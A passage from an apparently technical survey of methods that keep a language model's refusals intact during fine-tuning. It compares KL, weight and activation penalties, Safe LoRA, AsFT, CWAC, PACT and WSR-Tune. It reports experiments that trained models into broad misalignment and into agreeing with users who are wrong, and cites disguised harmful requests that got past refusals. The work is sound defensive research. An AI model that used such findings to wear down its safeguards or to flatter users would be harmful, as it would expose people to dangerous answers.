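The program compares the two models' output probabilities on the training examples themselves. Another defence penalised the squared distance between the two models' internal states at every fifth layer. A judge model then scored answers to 24 general questions and to 30 held-out questions on the training subject. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

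| Training subject | General questions, no penalty | General, KL penalty | General, internal-state penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the general misbehaviour, partly because Kaczér and colleagues chose its strength to reach this level while still allowing some learning. It also made the model learn the fine-tuning task less well, as the last two columns show. The task here was harmful, but the KL penalty could hinder learning a useful task just as much. The penalty on internal states had almost no effect at any strength up to 1.0, the largest tested, so it may have been too weak.

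The KL penalty's effect on performance in harmless tasks varied widely. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three levels with swapped operators. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0% or 1%, the same as before training. But on questions in Faroese, which were also nearly new to the model, accuracy was 45% with the penalty and 42% without.

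The failure on swapped operators is more severe than one would expect from the formula. If the reference model gives the correct token a probability of 0.0001, raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the task loss by about 9.1 and adds only about 0.8 to the penalty, so learning the token still lowers the total. Either training did not reach that solution, or the program averaged the two terms over different numbers of tokens.

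The strength of the penalty also matters. Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on school mathematics. Without a KL penalty, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it reached 88%, 78% and 61%, so the strongest penalty left the model slightly less accurate than it was before training.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) also used a KL penalty, in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, to train models that misbehave in only one subject. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the misbehaviour spread after a little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues suggest that misbehaviour spreads because general misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment does and is a more stable solution.

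This is a problem for penalties on weights. Suppose a model can fit harmful medical advice either by becoming generally malicious or by learning to mislead only patients. If becoming generally malicious takes a smaller weight change, L2-SP favours it, and L1-SP does too if that change is also smaller in L1 norm. A strong enough penalty would block both changes, but an intermediate one could push the model towards the worse one. This does not follow for a KL penalty, which measures how far the outputs have changed. Feng and colleagues also found in their experiments that limiting the weight change favoured a broad change in behaviour.

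### Staying close on examples of good behaviour

A KL penalty can be computed on data other than the fine-tuning data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues computed it on a small set of examples that show how the model should behave, and compared this approach with six other ways of using such examples or protecting earlier training.

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tested ways to confine the damage to medical questions. The good examples were about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers on other subjects. Mixing these into the training data made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but reduced performance on the medical task. The two best trade-offs came from the KL penalty on the same examples and from DPO on pairs of good and bad answers. Safe LoRA did worse than most methods.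 With every method, preserving more of the general behaviour meant learning less of the medical task.

The second experiment is closer to harmless fine-tuning. Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-weight Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. The researchers used corrections of false claims about capital cities as good examples. A KL penalty on these examples looked promising, as did matching the model's internal states. Removing the part of each task gradient that overlapped with the gradient from the good examples gave the best balance between improving at mathematics and not agreeing with false claims, although results varied widely over six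 random seeds.

How well this works depends on which examples the developer has. Corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic, but corrections about more distant subjects did not. By analogy, a KL penalty on refusals of requests about weapons might do little for requests about fraud. L1-SP needs no such examples and applies to every weight regardless of topic. That helps when a developer can't anticipate which harmful requests users will make, but it also means the penalty doesn't target the behaviour the developer wants to protect.

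### Why the results conflict

When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on only harmless data, the KL penalty that had worked well against emergent misalignment did almost nothing to preserve refusals. The harmful-answer rate was 33.5% with the penalty and 36.7% without it for Qwen2.5-7B, 43.6% and 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 17.8% and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. The penalty did not lower task scores either, which suggests it was weak.

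The choice of text used to compute the penalty may explain more of the difference than the penalty's strength does. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, the training data contained the bad answers and the reference model gave them low probability, so a KL penalty on that data opposed them directly. With harmless data, the same penalty keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were, but its answers to harmful requests can still change.

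This might also explain why a KL penalty can encourage hidden preferences. In a third kind of experiment, Feng and colleagues selected preference data that favoured a love of owls without mentioning owls, and trained a small OLMo model on it with DPO. Raising DPO's built-in KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.16 made the model write about owls more often, although a further increase to 0.64 undid some or all of this effect. No single example in such data is unusual under the reference model, so the penalty does little to counter what the examples have in common.

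The penalty may also fall mostly on the wrong tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and introduces a fine-tuning objective that limits how much fine-tuning changes them. In a KL penalty averaged over a 200-token answer, the first token has only 0.5% of the weight, even if it largely determines whether the model refuses.

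But in one set of experiments, closeness on harmless data did preserve refusals. Alssum and colleagues penalised the squared distance between the final internal states of the fine-tuned and safety-tuned models on the user's own data. The penalty cut the harmful-answer rate from 66.0% to 2.7% after mathematics training and from 46.4% to 4.3% after code training. It also lowered mathematics accuracy from 24.8% to 20.4% and the coding score from 20.7% to 18.9%. The result was far better than that of elastic weight consolidation on the same tasks, and it contradicts the idea that a penalty must be computed on harmful requests to protect refusals. Matching the whole internal state may be a stricter requirement than matching the probabilities of likely tokens, because it also penalises changes that have no visible effect on harmless answers.

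When harmful examples made up 20% of the user's mathematics data, the protection failed and the harmful-answer rate rose to 55.6%. At 10%, Alssum and colleagues report exactly the same rates as for clean data on all three tasks. Such a match is unlikely enough to suggest a copying error, so the protection could start to fail at a lower share of harmful examples than these figures indicate.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that limiting weight changes alone cannot stop a model's internal states from shifting, and proposes limiting both. A tight enough limit on the weights does stop the shift, because a model with unchanged weights has unchanged internal states, but it also stops the model from learning. At strengths meant to allow learning, weight penalties have given mixed results. Elastic weight consolidation halved the harmful-answer rate in one model without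 hurting task performance, did little in two others, and in the coding experiment preserved refusals mainly by preventing the model from learning to code.

A simpler alternative to all these penalties is to keep training the model on examples of safe behaviour. Alssum and colleagues stored 250 safety examples and trained the model to reproduce its original outputs on them. After mathematics training, the harmful-answer rate was 0.5% and accuracy was 22.0%. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of ordinary harmless examples, selected because misaligned models assigned them low probability. This reduced general misalignment about as much as the KL penalty did, without weakening what the model learned about its subject. Azarbal and colleagues got no benefit from mixing in a similar number of examples, but a more varied collection worked better, so the quality of the examples probably accounts for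 much of the disagreement.

Safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In the runs with 10% harmful mathematics data, Alssum and colleagues' model with stored safety examples refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for the model with the penalty on internal states and 1.3% for the model with no protection. A closeness penalty may therefore be useful even where safety examples protect refusals better, because the penalty doesn't train the model to refuse anything new.

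## Penalties that single out changes relevant to safety

L1-SP charges the same price for moving any weight. If two weights have equal gradients on the new task and refusals depend on only one of them, either both move or both stay. One way to fix this is to give each weight its own price:

Σ λ_j |δ_j|

Here λ_j is larger for weights to which refusals are more sensitive. A weight stays at its reference value if |g_j| ≤ λ_j. If two weights each have a gradient of 0.3, setting λ_j to 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second keeps the first fixed and lets the second move. Soft-thresholding works as before, with a separate threshold for each weight. No one seems to have tested this penalty on a language model's refusals, but researchers have tried several related methods.

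### Setting the prices

A simple choice is λ_j = c·|s_j|, where s_j is the slope of the refusal margin with respect to weight j. The penalty is then c·Σ|s_j||δ_j|. The sum Σ|s_j||δ_j| is at least |Σ s_j·δ_j|, the size of the first-order change in the margin, so the penalty limits how far the weight changes could lower the margin to first order.

Weighting the penalty also changes which weights move first. L1-SP first moves the weights with the largest task gradients, while the weighted penalty first moves those that improve the task most per unit of safety lost. Suppose moving each of four weights by one unit improves the task by (3, 1, 1, 1) and lowers the margin by (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). To improve the task by one unit, L1-SP moves the first weight by 1/3, which lowers the margin by 1. The weighted penalty moves one of the others by a full unit, which lowers the margin by only 0.1. However,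 this movement is three times as long, and first-order estimates get less reliable with distance. A weight with s_j = 0 would also move without penalty, so a developer would probably want a minimum penalty on every weight.

Statisticians already use weighted L1 penalties. The adaptive lasso, which Takada and Fujisawa compare with Transfer Lasso, weights each coefficient's penalty by 1/|β̃_j|^γ, where β̃_j is a first estimate and γ is positive. With γ = 1, a coefficient first estimated at 0.1 gets a weight of 10, and one estimated at 2 gets a weight of 0.5. As the data grow, and with a suitable λ, the method identifies exactly which coefficients are nonzero and estimates them as accurately as if the analyst had known in advance which ones they were. The ordinary lasso generally can't do both.

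Their Adaptive Transfer Lasso applies the same idea to differences. One of its two terms is

Σ |β̃_j|^γ · |β_j − β̃_j|

where β̃ is now the source estimate, so this term is a weighted L1-SP that holds large source coefficients more firmly than small ones. For regression they prove that the full method can keep the accuracy of a good source and also find the right nonzero coefficients. But the price depends on a coefficient's size, and a large weight in a network may have nothing to do with refusals. The form of the penalty carries over to fine-tuning, but the theorem doesn't.

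### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation sets its prices by sensitivity. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it to stop networks from losing an old task while they learn a new one. It adds to the new task's loss

(λ/2) Σ F_j δ_j²

where F_j is the Fisher information for weight j, the average over old examples of the squared slope of log P(answer | request). If the slopes for one weight on three refusals are 2, −2 and 1, then F_j = (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3. The plain average of the slopes is only 0.33, because two of them cancel. Squaring matters here because safety training has already pushed the average slope towards zero, even for weights that individual refusals depend on heavily.

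To test the weighting, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then trained it again on digits whose pixels they had shuffled in a fixed way. With the same squared penalty on every weight (L2-SP), the network forgot less but couldn't learn the new task properly. It learned the new task and kept the old one when the penalty on each weight was scaled by Fisher information. Fisher weighting had mixed results on refusals in tests by Alssum and colleagues and others.

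One possible reason is that elastic weight consolidation treats each weight separately. The loss of safety that Springer and colleagues derive, ½·δᵀFδ, uses the whole Fisher matrix, including the terms for pairs of weights. Suppose a thousand weights always have a slope of 1, and fine-tuning moves each of them by 0.01. Their effects add up, so δᵀFδ = (1,000 × 0.01)² = 100. Elastic weight consolidation leaves out the terms for pairs, so it gives only 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1.

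A weighted L1 penalty with λ_j proportional to √F_j avoids this underestimate. Because each pair term in the Fisher matrix is at most √(F_i·F_j) in size,

δᵀFδ ≤ (Σ √F_j · |δ_j|)²

In the example, both sides of the bound equal 100. The bound can also be far above the true value. If half of the thousand weights moved up and half moved down, the true value would be zero and the bound would still be 100.

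Another advantage of using √F_j is that it makes the penalty independent of one kind of rescaling. In a Llama model, doubling the weights in a neuron's weighted sum, but not those in its gate, and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. This doubles δ_j for the weights in the sum but halves their √F_j, so the product stays the same. The penalty still depends on rotations, and a minimum penalty coefficient would make it partly dependent on scale again.

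### When the prices are wrong

Fisher values should be computed from safety examples, meaning harmful requests and refusals, since Springer and colleagues show that the safety loss depends on how the model's answers change on those requests rather than on the user's data. The set of examples may not need to be large, since *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 images gave a stable estimate for image classifiers. Storing one Fisher value per weight in bf16 takes another 16 GB for a model with 8 billion weights.

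An estimate that is stable on one dataset can still be wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network that played an Atari game. They limited the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to their Fisher estimate, but the score still fell. They concluded that their method underestimated the importance of some weights.

For refusals, searches with different harmful datasets identify regions that overlap only partly, so λ_j would depend on which dataset the developer used. Suppose λ_j is 0.5 for weights that a search identifies and 0.1 for the rest, and only one of ten datasets identifies a certain weight. Averaging over the datasets gives that weight a penalty of 0.14, so a gradient of 0.3 would move it. Using the highest penalty from any dataset gives 0.5 and keeps the weight fixed, but this protects every weight that any dataset identifies and leaves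 less freedom to learn the new task. Small errors in λ_j do limited harm. With a curvature of 1, an error of 0.1 changes the weight's final position by at most 0.1. The values of λ_j can also become outdated, because the sensitivity of refusals changes during fine-tuning.

Freezing selected weights is the extreme case of a weighted L1 penalty, with λ_j infinite for some weights and zero for the others. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, report what is probably the closest evidence on whether such penalties work. They ranked the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat by the size of the safety loss's gradient, froze the top-ranked ones and trained the rest on school mathematics. They tested the model with harmful requests, both plain and disguised to get past its refusals. Freezing cut the average success rate of these requests from 20.8%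 to 9.2%, while mathematics accuracy fell only from 41.2% to 40.4%.

In another of their experiments, on a separately safety-trained Llama-2-7B, freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the weights reduced the success rate from 53.8% to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%, respectively. By contrast, Wei and colleagues found that freezing nearly half of the weights made no difference after training on 50 or more Alpaca examples. The training data and the tests differed, so it's hard to say why the results differ.

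Badly chosen weights might be worse than equal ones. Kim, Won and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, the method that Zhao and colleagues based on their safety neurons. On all six models in the comparison, harmful requests succeeded more often with SN-Tune than with no protection. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% with no protection.

### Safe LoRA

Instead of pricing individual weights, *Safe LoRA* (2024) restricts the direction in which they move together. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned one:

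V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The unaligned model is usually the base model that the developer released alongside the chat model, so the method needs no safety data. But V then contains everything the chat model learned after pretraining, not only its refusals.

After ordinary LoRA training has produced a change ΔW, the method calculates

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying by C keeps the part of a change that lies in the space spanned by V's columns. The method replaces ΔW with C·ΔW only in layers where the cosine between the two is below a threshold. For example, in a layer with two weights and V = (0.6, 0.8), multiplying by C turns a change of (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48), so both weights change instead of one.

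If V is square and has full rank, its columns span the whole space, so C is the identity and the projection does nothing. The matrices that *Safe LoRA* edits in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square, so the exact formula can help only if V has less than full rank.

The faster version that the paper recommends is C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. C rescales changes as well as selecting them, so it is not a projection. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it multiplies a change by ‖V‖_F/4,096 on average across all directions. If V's entries are around 0.001, then ‖V‖_F is about 4 and the average factor is about 0.001. Applying C would then nearly erase the layer's change, except along V's strongest directions. This may be why the safest version in the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored barely higher than the model before fine-tuning.

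In *Safe LoRA*'s test, Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on 100 harmful examples scored 1.06 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench. After Alpaca training, the scores were 1.05 and 6.35. Safe LoRA could have largely undone the training and still left the model with a good MT-Bench score. A good balance between safety and performance required changing about 11% of the layers in this model but 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

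### AsFT

Yang and colleagues apply a similar idea during training. Their method, AsFT, adds to the loss

λ · ‖(I − C)·ΔW‖²

which penalises the part of the change that does not lie along the alignment direction. In the two-weight example, the change (1, 0) leaves a remainder of (0.64, −0.48) and costs 0.64λ.

They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples and varied the share of harmful ones. Each cell gives the harmful-answer rate and then the task accuracy:

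| Share of harmful examples | No protection | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4%, 82.9% | 2.4%, 82.9% | 1.6%, 83.0% |
| 10% | 17.6%, 84.3% | 5.6%, 81.2% | 4.0%, 84.3% |
| 20% | 46.8%, 83.8% | 20.0%, 80.0% | 6.0%, 82.8% |

With entirely harmless data there was almost nothing to repair, so these results mainly show protection against harmful examples.

It is less clear that the alignment direction is responsible for AsFT's results. Yang and colleagues compare directions by their cosine, which treats V as one long list of numbers. If the penalty does the same, it exempts one direction out of 16.8 million in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and penalises all the others. Harmful updates were almost perpendicular to that direction, so the exemption would cover less than a millionth of their squared length. AsFT would then be almost the same as L2-SP applied to the LoRA product BA, and its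 results would be evidence about closeness penalties in general.

The exemption also covers movement backwards along the alignment direction, towards the unaligned model, because the formula ignores which way the weights move.

Other groups got much less consistent results. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained several models on data with 10% harmful examples. The cells again give the harmful-answer rate, here on HarmBench, and the task accuracy:

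| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | No protection | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 7.0%, 56.6% | 94.5%, 81.7% | 44.5%, 73.7% | 48.0%, 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentiment | 7.0%, 87.2% | 95.0%, 95.9% | 95.0%, 92.6% | 93.5%, 95.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 9.5%, 73.4% | 87.0%, 75.6% | 9.0%, 72.9% | 95.0%, 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 0.0%, 73.5% | 86.0%, 75.7% | 57.0%, 78.7% | 87.0%, 73.6% |

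Safe LoRA clearly succeeded only once, on Llama, and it left that model slightly worse at mathematics than before training, as one would expect if the method had erased most of what the model had learned. Alssum and colleagues found similar variation on LLaMA2-7B with the same share of harmful data. Safe LoRA cut the harmful-answer rate from 76.7% to 24.4% after mathematics training but only from 78.3% to 72.4% after sentiment training.

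Kim, Won and colleagues tested AsFT on harmless mathematics data. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 20.8% to 5.3% but also reduced accuracy from 41.2% to 19.7%. A strong L2-SP penalty would behave the same way. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, which probably explains some of these failures.

### Keeping the response to harmful requests fixed

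A large weight change can have no effect on a given request. If a neuron receives the inputs (1, 2), changing its two weights by (2, −1) changes its output by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* uses this fact in its method, coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC). The method runs harmful prompts through the aligned model and collects the inputs X to a weight matrix. It then builds a projection Π onto the directions in which these inputs have almost no component, and multiplies every gradient by Π. The resulting change satisfies ΔW·X ≈ 0, so the matrix's outputs on the harmful prompts barely change.

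The second part of the method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's internal state as a combination of a few features, to identify features linked to refusal. During training, it penalizes the squared change in those features on harmful prompts, which keeps them near their original values.

If every matrix satisfied ΔW·X = 0 exactly, the first layer's output on those prompts would be unchanged. The second layer would then receive the same input, and so on through the layers, up to the first token of the answer. The penalty on internal states helps because the weight constraint is approximate and covers only some of the matrices.

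These are the averages over sentiment, news classification and mathematics, with the harmful-answer rate first and the task accuracy second:

| Model | No protection | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5%, 85.0% | 18.9%, 78.1% | 10.8%, 85.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0%, 87.2% | 17.6%, 73.8% | 9.8%, 87.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5%, 85.8% | 33.7%, 74.3% | 24.2%, 85.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2%, 90.7% | 29.5%, 86.4% | 10.1%, 91.6% |

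The reported result is one of the best for any method of this kind, but some of the baselines look strange. Ordinary fine-tuning gave Llama-2-7B a mathematics score of 70.8%, whereas Kim, Won and colleagues got 41.2% from the same chat model. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the autoencoder trains on about 100 million tokens and every training step needs an extra batch of harmful prompts.

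Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, use a single direction in each layer. They paired 520 harmful requests with a refusal and with a compliant answer, and took the average difference between the model's internal states as the safety direction S. The penalty is

γ × average over layers of ((h_new − h_old)·S)²

where h_new and h_old are the internal states of the fine-tuned and original models. Movement at right angles to S costs nothing.

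They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. Without the penalty, harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. With the penalty, the rates were 10.0% and 11.3%. Scores on graduate-level science questions ended at 25.9% and 31.3%, somewhat below the 29.7% and 33.3% before training, and competition mathematics scores varied too much between runs to show a clear loss. Because the training data was harmless, this test is closer to the original problem than most. But only these two models lost safety in the way the method is meant to prevent, while a 14B Qwen, a Gemma and a Ministral model did not. They also did not compare the method with other defences.

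In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 almost eliminated movement along S in those layers, but harmful answers did not return to their original level because later layers still shifted. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 solved the problem. The damage had moved to unprotected layers, much as it did when Lee and colleagues froze part of Llama. An L1 penalty weighted heavily in only some layers might well fail in the same way.

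### Protecting about fifty tokens

Wang, Shi and colleagues constrain the model's output instead. They looked for tokens that are more probable under an aligned model than under its base model in responses to harmful requests. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the scores of the top fifty tokens in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of fifty random tokens had no such effect.

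The PACT method adds a KL penalty on these fifty tokens only. The target for each token is proportional to the reference model's probability times the token's safety weight, which is the average gap between the aligned and base models. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 in the reference model and safety weights of 3 and 1, their targets are 0.75 and 0.25. The penalty therefore isn't zero even when the model hasn't changed, and it pushes the model towards refusal as well as holding it near the reference. This may explain why Llama-3.1-8B ended with a harmful-answer rate of 0%, compared with 9.5% before fine-tuning.

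In the tests with 10% harmful data, PACT reduced Qwen's HarmBench rate to 29.5% on mathematics, 20.5% on sentiment and 13.5% on news classification, while keeping accuracy within about three points of ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of tokens contributed less than the paper's title suggests. On the news task, a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary gave a rate of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and adding the safety weights lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from mixing in predictions that the reference model made from the answer alone, without the request. With entirely harmless news data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%. PACT brought it to 6.0% but lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%.

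### Exact zeros in rotated coordinates

Kim, Won and colleagues propose WSR-Tune, which freezes weights after a change of coordinates. They collect a layer's inputs on harmful requests paired with refusals, find the directions in which these inputs are strongest, and use those directions as new axes. If W is the layer's weight matrix and U is the rotation, the weights in the new coordinates are W·U. They then freeze the 10% of these coordinates to which the safety loss is most sensitive and train the rest.

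On Llama-2-7B-Chat and school mathematics, freezing with the rotation cut the success rate of harmful requests to 6.9%, compared with 9.2% for freezing alone, but accuracy was 39.0% instead of 40.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the freezing, while the rotation added some safety and reduced accuracy slightly. The overall balance between safety and accuracy was good across other models. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, the success rate fell from 10.0% to 1.4% and accuracy rose from 45.9% to 49.6%.

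The original weights generally change even though the frozen coordinates do not. For example, if there are two weights and the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, freezing the first new coordinate and increasing the second by 1 changes the original weights by about −0.71 and 0.71.

The same rotation could be useful for the lasso. An L1 penalty on the entries of ΔW·U would give exact zeros in the new coordinates. For matrices that read from the residual stream, these zeros would no longer depend on how the developer had rotated the stream, because rotating it turns ΔW into ΔW·Qᵀ and U into Q·U, which leaves ΔW·U unchanged. The penalty weights λ_j could come from the safety gradients that WSR-Tune already calculates. No one seems to have tried this combination.

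| Method | What stays close to the reference | Extra data or models | Exact zeros in δ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted L1 | weights that refusals are sensitive to | safety examples | yes |
| Elastic weight consolidation | the same weights | safety examples | no |
| Safe LoRA | selected layers, outside the alignment directions | unaligned model | no |
| AsFT | nearly all directions in weight space | unaligned model | no |
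| CWAC | responses to harmful prompts | harmful prompts, sparse autoencoder | no |
| Safety-direction penalty | one direction in each chosen layer's states | paired refusals and compliant answers | no |
| PACT | probabilities of about fifty tokens | base model, harmful requests | no |
| WSR-Tune | selected rotated coordinates | safety examples | only after rotation |

All of these methods also need the reference model's weights, internal states or output probabilities.

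### If safety has no subspace of its own

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions in weight space that safety training changes most also matter for useful learning. If no part of weight space affects only safety, a penalty that protects safety should also make the new task harder to learn.

Kim, Won and colleagues accept that safety and task learning overlap in the original coordinates but argue that better coordinates can separate them. Their results and those for CWAC show that models can learn some tasks while keeping most of their refusals, which counters the strongest form of the objection, that any protection of safety must reduce learning by a similar amount. The results don't show that the methods have found a separate safety subspace. AsFT may work simply by keeping every weight change small, and PACT partly by teaching the model to refuse more. A fair test would freeze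 the same number of coordinates after a random rotation, or penalise a random direction of the same length, and compare the results at equal task accuracy.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues give more direct evidence that the overlap can be small. They compared the safety direction in a model's internal states with a direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. In the middle and later layers, the two directions pointed slightly against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.13. Better reasoning therefore came with a small but consistent shift away from refusal, and a penalty could block that shift without blocking much else.

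Most of these tests use narrow tasks such as mathematics and sentiment classification. General instruction data damaged Llama's refusals far more than mathematics did. It would be a harder test because the useful changes it produces are the most likely to overlap with the changes that weaken refusals.
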